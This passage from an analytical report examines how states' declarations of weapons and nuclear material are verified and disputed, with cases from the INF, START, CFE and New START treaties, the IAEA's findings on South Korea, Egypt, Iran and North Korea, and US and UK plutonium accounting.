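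Governments also have a reason to put shells in the special category. Hart notes that declaring old chemical weapons is politically easier for a government than being labelled a possessor, and that it can be unclear whether a shell dates from before or after 1946. Some governments are also reluctant to do historical research and would rather declare each shell as it turns up. They can truthfully say they didn't know about it, partly because they chose not to do the research.

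A forgotten stock is usually decayed, stored on a site nobody maintains, and older than the government that declares it. A stock kept for use needs guards, maintenance and a budget, which leave records.

### Activities that seemed too small to report

In 2004 and 2005 the IAEA's director general reported to the agency's board on nuclear experiments that South Korea and Egypt had failed to declare. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, reviews both cases in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) and thinks the board treated them too lightly.

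South Korea's experiments came to light as it prepared its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, which required it to report more than before. Officials said they had discovered in June 2004 that scientists at the state's atomic research institute had enriched small amounts of uranium, some of it with lasers. The scientists had also made uranium metal and had dissolved irradiated fuel in an experiment to separate plutonium. The government told the IAEA about the work and insisted that it had not known of or authorised it. The IAEA's board noted that the quantities were not significant and that there was no sign the experiments had continued.

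Egypt said its declarations were incomplete because it had been unclear about its obligations, especially for small quantities used in research. It had failed to declare 67 kg of uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kg of uranium metal, 9.5 kg of thorium compounds and some fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10 per cent. Between 1990 and 2003 its scientists had also irradiated small samples of uranium and thorium and dissolved them in undeclared laboratories. The IAEA found the first clues in published documents, including scientific papers by Egyptian researchers.

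Goldschmidt calls this a weak excuse. If publication could replace a declaration, he argues, a state with a secret programme could publish something somewhere and later claim a minor oversight. He also objects to judging such cases by the weight of the material. Iran's undeclared experiments used about 400 kg of the same uranium compound, which could also be called a small amount, but the board did not consider the experiments trivial.

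He is persuasive on the legal point, because a state's duty to report nuclear material does not depend on why it failed to. But a state that breached that duty may still have a believable excuse. Scientists who publish their results under their own names are probably not taking part in a cover-up, and an official who has never heard of their work can't report it. Egypt's explanation is more plausible for a few grams in a laboratory than for 67 kg of imported material that belonged in its initial report. South Korea's government instead said it had not known, and it would have been hard to argue that laser enrichment was too minor to mention.

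Small experiments leave papers, notebooks, contaminated equipment and people who remember them, but they rarely show up in a national material balance because the amounts are too small to change the rounded figures.

### Deliberate concealment

The most obvious motive for leaving weapons out of a declaration is to keep them. A government may want a reserve in case the other side cheats, or it may never have meant to disarm. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that OPCW inspectors found a large cache of undeclared chemical weapons in Syria in 2026, with the help of the government that had replaced Bashar al-Assad's.

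Another motive is to hide past violations. A truthful first declaration can amount to a confession, so a state may omit even equipment it no longer wants. It must then repeat the omission in each later report or reveal it. The IAEA's director general concluded in November 2003 that Iran had "concealed many aspects of its nuclear activities", and some of the undeclared work was long past by then. This motive can outlast the programme, so a state may resist inspection of a disused building as strongly as one still in use.

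States also protect secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty. The United States has set aside 128 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for naval reactors, and it treats the design of the fuel as highly sensitive. A government in that position might leave material out of a declaration to protect its submarines, not to make extra bombs. It can do this openly, as the United States does by including a line for classified transactions in its uranium account (0.3 tonnes up to 1996), so readers can see roughly how much is missing. If a state doesn't disclose the omission, an inspector who discovers the material can't know that the state was protecting its submarines. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that a state could also exaggerate how much fuel its navy needs and divert the excess.

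Efforts to conceal can leave traces, such as freshly levelled ground, equipment removed just before a visit, files missing on only one subject, or witnesses whose accounts agree too well.

### Can inspectors tell error from deceit?

Four signs seem to separate the two. Each has some value, and each has misled or could easily mislead.

The direction of an error is weak evidence of whether it was deliberate. A cheat will normally declare too little. Honest errors in measurement and arithmetic should fall on both sides of the truth, but most of the honest causes described above are omissions, which always make the total too low. Germany's reports have left out its plutonium abroad every year since 1996, apparently because nobody had added it up. Suppose that 95 per cent of deceptive errors understate the stock, and 80 per cent of honest ones do too. An inspector who began with even odds and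 then found an understatement should raise the probability of deceit only to 54 per cent. An overstatement doesn't prove innocence either, since a state could exaggerate its naval needs.

The size of a gap is usually judged against measurement uncertainty, and only a gap larger than the instruments' likely error needs further explanation. A large gap rules out measurement error but not other honest explanations. States should know their separated plutonium to well within 100 kg, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, yet Japan's declaration left out 640 kg in the Genkai fuel because of a category on a form. At the other extreme, Iran tested centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, with 1.6 kg of undeclared uranium hexafluoride, too little for any national balance to reveal.

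Military value can help show whether an omission was deliberate, because a cheat has little reason to hide something useless, but it can mislead in both directions. The same 1.6 kg had almost no value as material and mattered because of what Iran learned from using it. If Albania's account is true, its government overlooked 16 tonnes of working chemical agent, which a cheat would have wanted to keep. Judging by value also requires knowing what the owner wanted the item for, which is usually the point in dispute.

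Diplomats seem to trust a state's behaviour under questioning more than any other sign, but it can mislead. Cooperation weighed heavily with the IAEA's board in the South Korean case. South Korea did volunteer the information, but Goldschmidt writes that it had at first taken steps that could be read as attempts to conceal its failures. Libya is a stronger example of misleading cooperation. It gave the IAEA more access than its agreements required and accepted American help to make its chemical weapons declaration accurate, yet chemical weapons it had never declared came to light after Muammar Gaddafi fell. Defensive behaviour can also mislead, because officials may be embarrassed, or may not know the answer and refuse to admit it. The Japanese official who insisted that the Genkai fuel was exempt was wrong, but nothing suggests that he was hiding a bomb programme.

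The signs are more useful together, but they aren't independent. A large omission of high military value will also be an understatement, so counting it as three warnings exaggerates the evidence. Inspectors learn more by testing the explanation for the error, because the events behind an honest mistake have consequences someone can check. If 640 kg of plutonium was in an idle reactor, the fuel should come out unirradiated and the next year's stock should rise by that amount, as it did. Albania's explanation is harder to test. Old guard rosters or maintenance bills might show who knew about the bunker after 1985, but the government says it doesn't even have records of how the weapons got there.

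## Counting weapons one by one: missile and conventional arms treaties

Missiles, aircraft and tanks are easier to declare than plutonium because inspectors only have to count them. But the parties first have to agree which objects belong on the list, where each site ends, and whose weapons they are. The hardest disputes under the INF and CFE treaties were about these questions rather than the counts.

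### Building the INF baseline

The first INF figures appear in the treaty's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* (1987), which the Federation of American Scientists hosts. They describe both sides' forces as of 1 November 1987, five weeks before the signing. For each site, the two countries gave the coordinates, to the second of latitude and longitude, and the number and type of missiles, launchers and support equipment. A site diagram marked the boundary of the area open to inspection. Photographs and a list of lengths, diameters and weights described each type of missile.

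Both sides updated these figures when the treaty took effect on 1 June 1988. The US agency that ran the inspections lists the new figures in its official history, which is on the Federation of American Scientists website, and the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) gives the totals for all 13 years of inspections.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Items declared, June 1988 | 2,332 | 5,439 |
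| Missiles among them | 846 | 1,846 |
| Launchers among them | 289 | 825 |
| Sites declared | 31 | 130 |
| Baseline inspections received, July and August 1988 | 31 | 114 |
| Inspections of all kinds received, 1988 to 2001 | 540 | 851 |

The State Department counts 133 Soviet sites, not 130, so official accounts differ even for this unusually careful declaration. The missile figures had also changed since November. The American total had fallen from 859 to 846, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, while the Soviet total had risen. The two sides corrected their site diagrams by exchanging diplomatic notes before the treaty took effect. Under the terms the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, no correction could remove a building or a road from the area open to inspection.

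Inspectors then had from the 30th to the 90th day to visit the declared sites, and did so from 1 July to 29 August. A team flew to an agreed point of entry and had 24 hours to name the site it would inspect. The hosts then had nine hours to get the team there, and the inspection could last 24 hours. Inspectors could look inside any building, container or vehicle large enough to hold an item covered by the treaty. Their job was to confirm the declared figures or, if necessary, correct them.

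American teams covered 129 of the 130 Soviet sites, all except the Votkinsk missile factory, where a permanent team moved in that July. According to the same official history, on the Federation of American Scientists website, inspectors from both sides recorded 7,681 items, about 99 per cent of the 7,771 declared. Destruction was already under way by mid-August, which may account for some of the 90 they did not record.

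The rule about size works only if both sides know how big a missile is. An American team led by Navy Commander John Williams went to six Soviet sites and picked at random one missile, one launcher and one piece of equipment of each type. The team measured and weighed them without relying on the declared dimensions, and a Soviet team did the same with the American missiles. Later inspectors used these measurements to tell banned missiles from permitted ones and to decide which sheds were too small to need searching.

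After the baseline period, each side sent a full update every six months and notifications in between. Each side gave 30 days' notice before it began destroying missiles, and reported a missile's journey within 48 hours after it ended. If a side had declared 40 missiles at a base and then reported that four had left, an inspector arriving at short notice should have found 36. The United States could make 20 of these short-notice visits a year at first, and 10 a year in the last five years.

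### START I and its small corrections

START I let both sides keep large numbers of weapons, so its baseline had to stay accurate for the treaty's 15 years. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* (2010) quotes a 1991 State Department summary that lists twelve kinds of inspection and exhibition. At a technical exhibition, the owner displays a missile or launcher so that the other side can check its declared dimensions. A distinguishability exhibition shows how to tell similar weapons apart, such as a nuclear bomber and one equipped only for conventional weapons.

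The Soviet Union broke up before the treaty took effect in December 1994, leaving its long-range weapons in four countries. The parties exchanged new data in January 1995. Baseline inspections were due to start that month, but Russia asked for a delay until mid-April, partly because of the winter weather, and the parties settled on 1 March. By 28 June inspectors had made 35 baseline visits to American facilities, according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Adherence to and Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1997), which covers events in 1995.

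The visits led to complaints, some of which the United States accepted. At a test range in California, Russian inspectors found a covered object they couldn't identify. The treaty entitled them to measure it, but their American escorts didn't let them. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that this violated the treaty. It also acknowledged that the United States had made errors because its arms control agreements required so much data and so many notifications. The agency said the United States had told its partners about these errors.

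Complaints like these went to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, where the parties met to settle questions about the treaty. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995) records several answers the United States gave there in December 1995. Russian inspectors had noticed a Poseidon submarine missile at a naval museum in Washington. It was an inert mock-up that had stood there since 1980 and had been left off the list of static displays by mistake. The United States promised to add it at the next update. It also supplied a new site diagram for the California test range that put a launcher there inside the inspectable area.

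The Minuteman I missile posed a more awkward problem. The United States had retired it but still kept a few, stored in stages. Its first stage had the same dimensions as those of the Minuteman II and III, which counted under the treaty and which inspectors counted by their first stages. An inspector could therefore have found more first stages than the declaration allowed for and suspected hidden missiles. The United States said that it declared the number and location of its Minuteman Is every six months, and that it had put decals on their first stages so that inspectors could recognise them. It had already marked the other two types with the numerals II and III because their first stages were identical to each other.

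Declarations were also corrected under New START. In 2014 Russia reported that it had 906 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers on 1 March. The website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces reported that the State Department published a corrected total of 905 on 1 July. The site's editor, Pavel Podvig, didn't know the cause, but said that such corrections had happened a few times under START and that a bomber's operational status could be hard to determine. The mistake was about 0.1 per cent of the total, and the treaty's limit of 800 didn't apply until 2018.

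Corrections like these were easy because the parties could look at the same object, and the declaring party lost almost nothing by changing the entry.

### The SS-23s in Eastern Europe

The INF Treaty banned the SS-23, a mobile Soviet missile, and in October 1989 the Soviet Union announced that it had destroyed all of its SS-23s. In March 1990 East Germany said it was destroying some of its own. The Soviet Union turned out to have transferred 72 of the missiles to its allies, 24 each to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. The Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) dates the transfers to two years before the treaty was signed.

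American intelligence had missed the 72 SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe. Hyde (1990) gives the details in *The SS-23 Issue*, a speech to Congress by Henry Hyde, the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee and a critic of the treaty's verification. The Soviet Union had declared 200 SS-23s when it signed the treaty and 239 when the treaty took effect, while in 1988 the Pentagon had published only that there were more than 75. With such a weak estimate, the United States had little basis for questioning either figure. Even after the discovery, estimates of the missiles in Eastern Europe ranged from fewer than 50 to about 100. The 72 were nearly a quarter of the combined Soviet and Eastern European stock of 311.

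Moscow replied that it had no duty to destroy or even report the missiles, because it had given them away before signing and its allies weren't parties to the treaty. American officials considered this account probably accurate but unsatisfactory, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). They accused the Soviet Union of bad faith, partly because it had objected strongly during the negotiations to American-made Pershing missiles that belonged to West Germany.

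The history of the negotiations weakens the American complaint. Richter explains that the Soviet Union had wanted a treaty with several parties, which would have bound West Germany to scrap its Pershings. The United States insisted on a treaty with the Soviet Union alone, and West Germany promised separately to destroy its missiles. The two-party treaty therefore left the missiles of both sides' allies out of the declarations. If the transfers happened when Moscow said they did, its declaration was complete by the treaty's terms, although it gave the US Senate a misleading picture of how many SS-23s would remain. Hyde doubted that the United States could ever confirm the date of the transfers, because it had collected so little information at the time.

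American inspectors visited Soviet missile bases in East Germany and Czechoslovakia in the summer of 1988. Both countries already had SS-23s of their own, but the inspectors had no right to visit the East German and Czechoslovak armies' bases. When the Soviet Union finished destroying its declared missiles in 1991, it had destroyed 239 SS-23s, exactly the number it had declared. Neither figure included the other 72.

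No treaty procedure ended the dispute. The United States pressed the new owners one by one, and by 1997 Germany and the Czech Republic had destroyed their missiles. Bulgaria and Slovakia still kept fewer than ten each, citing cost, the environment and national security, according to the Arms Control Association. The United States had at least secured the destruction of the connecting sections needed to fit nuclear warheads to the missiles. The owners had destroyed the last of the allied missiles by 2002, but INF inspectors did not verify the destruction.

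### The 1990 conventional forces dispute

On 18 November 1990, the day before the CFE Treaty was signed, officials from its 22 states laid out books of data on long tables in a Vienna palace and collected copies of one another's. The Soviet figures surprised them. The US inspection agency's history, on the Federation of American Scientists website, shows how much they had changed since 1988:

| Soviet equipment west of the Urals | July 1988 | August 1990 | November 1990 |
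|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 41,580 | 24,898 | 20,694 |
| Artillery | 42,400 | 18,300 | 13,828 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 57,800 | 32,320 | 29,348 |

The total in these three categories had fallen by 55 per cent in a little over two years. According to the agency's history, American officials told President Bush that the Soviet declaration was 20,000 to 40,000 items short. Soviet diplomats answered that their army had destroyed, exported or converted some of the equipment and had moved much of the rest east of the Urals, where the treaty didn't apply.

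The Soviet answer withstood scrutiny. On 13 October the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had sent the American secretary of state, James Baker, a letter listing the transfers, and its figures supported the declaration. In January 1991 American intelligence cut its estimate of the gap to between 2,000 and 3,000 items. Its first estimate had been roughly ten times too high, which shows that when another state's intelligence conflicts with a declaration, the intelligence is not always right.

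The move was also legal, because no one had yet signed the treaty, but it changed what the treaty would achieve. Officials had expected the Warsaw Pact to destroy about 100,000 weapons, and the transfers cut that roughly in half, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fewer Warsaw Pact Weapons to Be Destroyed* (1990). The transfers also reduced the number of inspections, because a state that declared fewer units and depots had to accept fewer visits. The United States had expected the Soviet Union to declare more than 1,900 units and depots, but the Soviet data listed fewer than half as many, the Los Angeles Times reported.

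The other part of the dispute concerned equipment that had stayed west of the Urals. The Soviet Union had reassigned three army divisions to the naval infantry and set up new coastal defence units, and it claimed that the treaty didn't cover naval forces. It also left out vehicles belonging to its nuclear missile troops and several smaller organisations. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, these exclusions left more than 6,000 items uncounted. All 21 other states rejected the Soviet reading of the treaty.

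The treaty allowed 90 days, until February 1991, for correcting the first data. In December 1990, the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, refused to discuss the naval units with American negotiators visiting Moscow. Their leader, James Woolsey, told him that the United States would accept this "over my dead body". Before the 90 days ended, the Soviet Union conceded some of the smaller organisations' equipment but still left out almost 5,500 items. Baker announced that the president would not send the treaty to the Senate.

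The two governments settled the matter in talks that spring, to the annoyance of some other parties, and all 22 states endorsed the result in Vienna on 14 June 1991. Under a legally binding statement, the Soviet Union could keep the equipment in its naval infantry and coastal defence units, but it had to remove an equal amount elsewhere: 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. It also accepted challenge inspections of those units. The 1,701 vehicles of the nuclear missile troops got a separate ceiling. The drafters deliberately described the naval equipment without saying whether the treaty limited it, so neither side had to give up its interpretation. Half of the 933 tanks had to come from the area west of the Urals, and the Soviet negotiators agreed to round 466.5 up to 467.

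For the equipment already east of the Urals, the Soviet Union made only a political pledge to destroy or convert 14,500 items there by the end of 1995. There would be no inspections, but the work would leave enough evidence for satellites to see. Russia inherited the pledge and had dealt with almost 7,000 items by late 1995, according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Six weeks before the deadline, it announced that it couldn't afford to finish in time. According to the official history on the Federation of American Scientists website, Russia argued that the weather had ruined the equipment anyway, and the other parties later accepted a new deadline of 2000.

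### Why stored and mobile weapons are harder

A state can't easily omit a missile silo or a submarine from its declaration without being noticed. Satellites can photograph both, neither fits in an ordinary building, and building another takes years. If a declaration leaves out a silo, the other side may well know before its inspectors arrive. The baseline inspection is then manageable, because inspectors are checking the contents of places that both sides already know about.

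Satellites are much less useful for counting tanks kept in sheds. A 1991 US Senate report, on the Federation of American Scientists website, explains why American intelligence lost track of the Soviet equipment in late 1990. Much of it came from disbanded units or covered storage, so analysts couldn't tell when it had left. The report suggests that Soviet data, inspections and human sources would have reduced the uncertainty, but the treaty's inspections couldn't begin until it took effect in 1992. The Senate committee could tolerate some uncertainty because it thought a large violation would involve about 20,000 items, enough for some 25 divisions. The same absolute error would have been intolerable under a treaty that limited a few hundred missiles.

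Mobile missiles combine the two problems, since they are few, valuable and easy to move. An inspector who counts ten at one base on Monday and ten at another on Thursday may have counted the same ten twice. START I therefore added extra rules for them. Each party had to keep its mobile launchers in restricted areas of no more than five square kilometres, with at most ten launchers in each. Seven times a year, a party could ask the other to display its mobile launchers in the open to be counted by satellite. Inspectors also watched the gates of the factories that assembled the missiles, so they could count new missiles without having to find the bases.

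These rules were not always followed. The Heritage Foundation quotes a 2005 State Department finding that Russia had kept SS-25 launchers outside their restricted areas for long periods. Russia eventually agreed to let inspectors visit the site where it kept them.

Giving each weapon its own number, called a unique identifier, helps inspectors avoid double counting. New START required one for every long-range missile and heavy bomber. If inspectors read the same number at two bases, they know they have seen one missile twice, and if the missile isn't where the database lists it, they can raise the discrepancy. But a missile that the owner never declares has no number in the database, so identifiers can help reveal an incomplete declaration only if an undeclared missile turns up where someone can inspect it. Proposals for tracking AI chips include the same idea.

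### Did New START verify too little?

New START limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads counted on them, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. START I had counted every missile of a given type as carrying the same agreed number of warheads. Under New START, each side instead declared how many warheads were actually on each missile, as the US government explains in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, hosted by the International Panel on Fissile Materials. Each bomber still counted as one warhead, whatever it could carry.

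The parties kept a shared database and reported changes to it. If a crew took a missile out of its silo for maintenance, for example, the missile and the silo both became non-deployed, and the party that owned them had to report the change within five days. Each party also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory, so that the other side's satellites could watch for it.

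The Heritage Foundation published the main conservative case against New START before the Senate voted on it. The treaty cut annual inspections from 28 to 18 and gave the host 24 hours instead of nine to prepare a site. It also dropped the restricted areas for mobile launchers and the inspectors at the factory gates. START I had required the parties to share flight data from almost every missile test, while New START required it for at most five a year. The critics thought a treaty with deeper cuts needed more checking than START I had.

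Bryan Smith, who had studied New START for Republicans on the Senate intelligence committee, concentrates on warheads and spare missiles in *Verification After the New START Treaty* (Smith, 2020). The treaty allowed ten warhead inspections a year, covering 2 to 3 per cent of the force, and Smith argues that nobody could infer the total number of warheads from so few missiles. The treaty also put no limit on non-deployed mobile missiles, so Russia could build and store as many as it liked, then load them onto hidden launchers in a crisis. Smith nevertheless accepts that Russia appeared to have complied.

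Supporters replied that the new treaty needed less checking because it limited different things. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Verification* (2011) points out that ten of the 18 inspections could each do work that had taken two under START I, making the 18 equivalent to 28 of the earlier inspections. They also had to cover only 35 sites, down from 70. By that count each site got twice as much inspection, although the actual number of visits per site rose by only about 30 per cent. START I had limited what a missile type could carry, and flight data had helped the parties enforce those limits, but New START had no such limits. In 2008 the Bush administration had already proposed a successor treaty without permanent inspectors at Votkinsk.

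The supporters have the stronger argument about warheads. Russia had declared a warhead count for every missile and each visit checked one of those counts, so inspectors didn't need to estimate the whole force from ten visits. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes the physicist Ivan Oelrich's calculation that if a tenth of Russia's missiles had carried more warheads than declared, ten random inspections would have had about a two-in-three chance of catching one, rising to about 90 per cent if a fifth had.

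The critics are more convincing on mobile missiles. US inspectors at the Votkinsk factory gate had counted the missiles leaving the plant, whereas the 48-hour notices came from Russia, and satellites could only partly replace the inspectors. Linton Brooks, who negotiated START I, said the old fear of large numbers of spare missiles had proved not to be a real worry. That was a judgment about Russia's intentions and finances, which could change even if every declared figure was correct.

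New START expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. No inspections had taken place since March 2020. Schneider (2026), a hostile critic of Russia's record, reports in *The INF Treaty and New START* that the United States kept to the limits until the treaty expired and appeared to be doing so afterwards. He also cites a 2026 State Department statement that Russia had probably exceeded the central limits more than once in the previous few years. Now that the treaty has ended, neither country has to exchange data or tell the other when a missile moves, and neither can send inspectors to check the last figures it received.

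## Finding discrepancies by reconstructing past production

Plutonium and enriched uranium have to be measured rather than counted, because inside a plant the material may be a solution in a tank, a powder in a glovebox or a film on the inside of a pipe. Two measurements rarely agree exactly, so even an honest declaration is partly an estimate. To test a declaration, inspectors add up everything the state made or received, subtract what it used or threw away, and compare the result with what is there now.

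### The material balance

The calculation has four terms:

inventory difference = opening stock + receipts − removals − measured closing stock

The first three terms give the stock that should exist according to the records. A positive difference is an apparent loss, and a negative one an apparent gain. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For*, the difference should be zero at a site that handles only countable items, so any other result points to a problem such as an accounting mistake. (The same would apply to a balance for AI chips.) Some difference is normal at a site that dissolves, grinds or melts nuclear material.

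The significance of a difference depends on the measurement errors in all four terms. If the errors are independent, analysts find the standard deviation of the difference, written σ, by squaring the standard deviation of each term, adding the squares and taking the square root. Suppose the standard deviations are 4 kg for the opening stock, 6 kg for receipts, 2 kg for removals and 5 kg for the closing stock. The squares add up to 81, so σ is 9 kg.

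The IAEA usually calls a difference statistically significant if it is more than 2σ or 3σ from zero. The choice depends on how many false alarms the agency will tolerate. If nothing were missing, chance would still produce a significant difference about 5 per cent of the time at 2σ and about 0.3 per cent of the time at 3σ. In the example, a difference of 30 kg would be significant at either threshold, but 12 kg would not be, even though that is more than enough plutonium for a bomb. The test shows only that measurement error could explain the 12 kg. A state could exploit this by removing material, leaving the shortfall in its published difference and blaming measurement error.

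The problem grows with the size of the plant. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005), by Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, revisits a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for Japan's Rokkasho plant, which was designed to extract plutonium from 800 tonnes of used reactor fuel a year. Miller assumed a measurement error of 1 per cent and one stocktaking a year, which gives a σ of about 75 kg. An alarm set at 1.645σ gives false alarms 5 per cent of the time, and a real loss must exceed that threshold by another 1.645σ to trigger the alarm 95 per cent of the time. The smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect was therefore 3.29σ, or 246 kg, which is more than 30 significant quantities.

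### The American plutonium account

In 1996 the United States published an account of its government-owned plutonium from 1944 to September 1994. *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2012) updates it to September 2009. The figures are in tonnes:

| | 1994 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock, 1944 | 0 | 0 |
| Receipts | 111.4 | 111.7 |
| Removals | 9.2 | 14.0 |
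| Discards to waste, included in removals | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Closing stock | 99.5 | 95.4 |
| Inventory difference | 2.8 | 2.4 |

For 1994 the balance is 0 + 111.4 − 9.2 − 99.5 = 2.7 tonnes, and the entry for classified transactions and rounding brings it to 2.8. That is 350 significant quantities of 8 kg each, but only 2.5 per cent of all the plutonium the government had ever acquired. Nobody outside the government can apply the 2σ test, because the account gives no standard deviation for the total. The difference would pass as ordinary measurement error if σ were 1.4 tonnes or more.

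The 1996 account balances because it lists the 2.8 tonnes among removals, next to the plutonium used in nuclear tests. The listing doesn't mean that anyone took the 2.8 tonnes away, and some of it may never have existed. Government production reactors supplied 103.4 tonnes of the receipts, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Plutonium Removals* acknowledges that the calculations used to predict reactor output were less accurate before the late 1960s. If those calculations overestimated production, the account would show a loss of plutonium that was never produced.

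The department says it has always investigated differences for signs of theft. It points out that 68 per cent of the total arose before the late 1960s, and that the sites handling the most plutonium had the largest differences. Both patterns fit measurement error, but they are weaker evidence against theft than they seem, because a thief would also do best at a busy plant with poor instruments. Workers' findings when they closed the plants are more convincing.

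### Why an honest state can have a gap this large

Random errors partly cancel out over time, while a bias keeps accumulating. Suppose a country makes 2 tonnes of plutonium a year for 50 years, and each year's measurement has a random error of 1 per cent, or 20 kg. The combined random error after 50 years is 20 × √50, or about 140 kg. If the instruments instead read 1 per cent too high every year, the total error is 1 tonne. A gap of several tonnes in a large programme is therefore more likely to come from a few lasting biases than from many small random errors.

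Waste is the most likely place for such a bias. Plutonium spread thinly through rags, sludge and discarded pipes is hard to measure, and if a plant throws away more than it records, the unrecorded part appears to be missing. Plutonium also sticks to ducts and equipment, where nobody can measure it well until the plant is taken apart.

The American difference shrank by 0.4 tonnes between the two accounts because workers recovered about 0.3 tonnes of plutonium while emptying Rocky Flats, a Colorado factory that had made plutonium parts for warheads, and 0.1 tonnes at Hanford, a production site in Washington state. Waste increased by much more because the department had reclassified scrap that it once meant to recycle. This moved plutonium from the stock to the removals and left the difference unchanged.

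Much of the plutonium still unaccounted for may be buried in Idaho. Rocky Flats had recorded 332.5 kg of plutonium in the waste it discarded between 1954 and 1970 and sent there. A joint study by the two sites in 1995 raised the figure to 1,101 kg. It raised the 1966 figure from 32 to 153 kg but lowered those for 1967 and 1968. Entering the extra 769 kg in the balance would account for nearly all of the 0.9 tonnes still missing at Rocky Flats and reduce the national difference to about 1.6 tonnes.

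Hanford shows why such corrections need care. In 1974 the site estimated that its waste held 0.4 tonnes more plutonium than its loss records showed. According to the waste appendix of the 1996 account (on the Federation of American Scientists website), the site might have counted some plutonium twice, or the extra might already have been part of the inventory difference. The surviving records weren't enough to determine which.

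A foreign inspector would have a further reason for caution, because the IAEA classes discards to waste among the entries that a state could use to set its difference to any value it liked if nobody checked them. The Idaho revision is plausible because instruments in the 1950s and 1960s measured waste drums badly, but it rests on the sites' own records and calculations. Plutonium scraped out of a duct and weighed is better evidence than a higher estimate of the amount in a burial trench.

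Modern civilian plants have had the same problem. Lyman describes a fuel factory at Tokai in Japan where the difference reached about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994. Most of it was apparently powder stuck inside the gloveboxes, but instruments could measure the powder only to within about 15 per cent, or about 10 kg, so the IAEA couldn't exclude the loss of a bomb's worth. The operator spent $100 million cleaning and replacing equipment, and reduced the difference to less than 10 kg by November 1996. At a nearby reprocessing plant, which extracted plutonium from used fuel, Japan reported in 2003 that 206 kg less plutonium had arrived than reactor operators estimated they had sent. It later attributed 147 kg to waste, fuel cladding and radioactive decay, leaving 59 kg. Lyman doubted that anyone could know these amounts so precisely.

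Sometimes the records are accurate and the missing material has left the process. In 2005 a broken pipe at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant leaked a solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium onto the floor of a sealed cell. Several safety indicators were faulty, and the plant's material accountants were the first to notice the problem, eight months after the leak began.

### The uranium account and the British surplus

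The American account of highly enriched uranium has a gap of 3.2 tonnes of uranium-235, or 128 significant quantities (25 kg each for this material). A draft of the account, *Highly Enriched Uranium*, attributes half of it to government sites and half to private companies. The largest gap at a company was 345 kg, at a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania.

The national total offsets apparent losses at some government sites with apparent gains at others. The losses come to about 2,050 kg of uranium-235 and the gains to about 440 kg. Savannah River, a government site in South Carolina, had 422 kg more than its books showed. Theft can't explain a gain, so the Savannah River figure shows that ordinary errors at a single site could reach hundreds of kilograms.

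A close match can also be misleading. The published account left a mismatch of 0.4 tonnes between the calculated and actual stocks of uranium-235, while in the *Highly Enriched Uranium* draft the two agree exactly. But for total uranium, counting all isotopes, the draft's calculated stock is 9.6 tonnes below the actual stock, probably because nobody could find the records of uranium blended at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee before 1976. The blending had added mostly other isotopes, so the missing records barely affected the uranium-235 figures.

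The 0.29-tonne discrepancy in Britain's plutonium account is a surplus. The UK Government's *Plutonium and Aldermaston* records 16.83 tonnes arriving at the weapons centre up to March 1999 and 13.61 tonnes leaving, which should have left 3.22 tonnes. The actual stock was 3.51 tonnes. The formula above gives an inventory difference of −0.29 tonnes, but Britain reports it as a positive number because it subtracts the book stock from the physical stock.

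A surplus of 36 significant quantities proves little about whether any plutonium is missing. It suggests that Britain failed to record some arrivals, but nobody knows how much plutonium they contained. If the unrecorded arrivals came to 0.5 tonnes, then 0.21 tonnes would have left without a record. The study covers only movements in and out of Aldermaston. It did not trace plutonium back to the reactors, so it could not have revealed whether they had made more than Britain's books showed.

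The UK Ministry of Defence states in *The United Kingdom's Defence Nuclear Weapons Programme* that it did not believe any of the states concerned would ever account with absolute accuracy for all the material they had made for weapons. It noted similar discrepancies in the American account and in South Africa's uranium balance. The ministry still thought the reconstruction worth doing, because it was a sign of good faith and showed that the declared stock was consistent with declared production. That is a fair assessment for a state with tonnes of plutonium, but a small programme can be held to a stricter standard because its measurement errors are only grams or kilograms.

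### North Korea's first declaration

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985. It then had 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement, Carlson notes, but did not do so until 1992. When the agreement took effect on 10 April, the country had been running a small graphite-moderated reactor at Yongbyon for about six years. It had also started building a large reprocessing plant there, which it called the Radiochemical Laboratory.

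North Korea submitted its initial report on 4 May 1992. Accounts usually put the plutonium it declared at about 90 grams, roughly 1 per cent of a significant quantity. North Korea said it had separated this plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single campaign.

IAEA inspectors arrived that month and took samples of the plutonium and of the liquid waste from reprocessing. The proportions of plutonium isotopes depend on how long the fuel has spent in the reactor, and reprocessing does not change them. Traces of plutonium left in the waste should therefore match the plutonium that the operators extracted from the same fuel. The samples did not match, and the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) explains that the results suggested North Korea had plutonium it had not declared.

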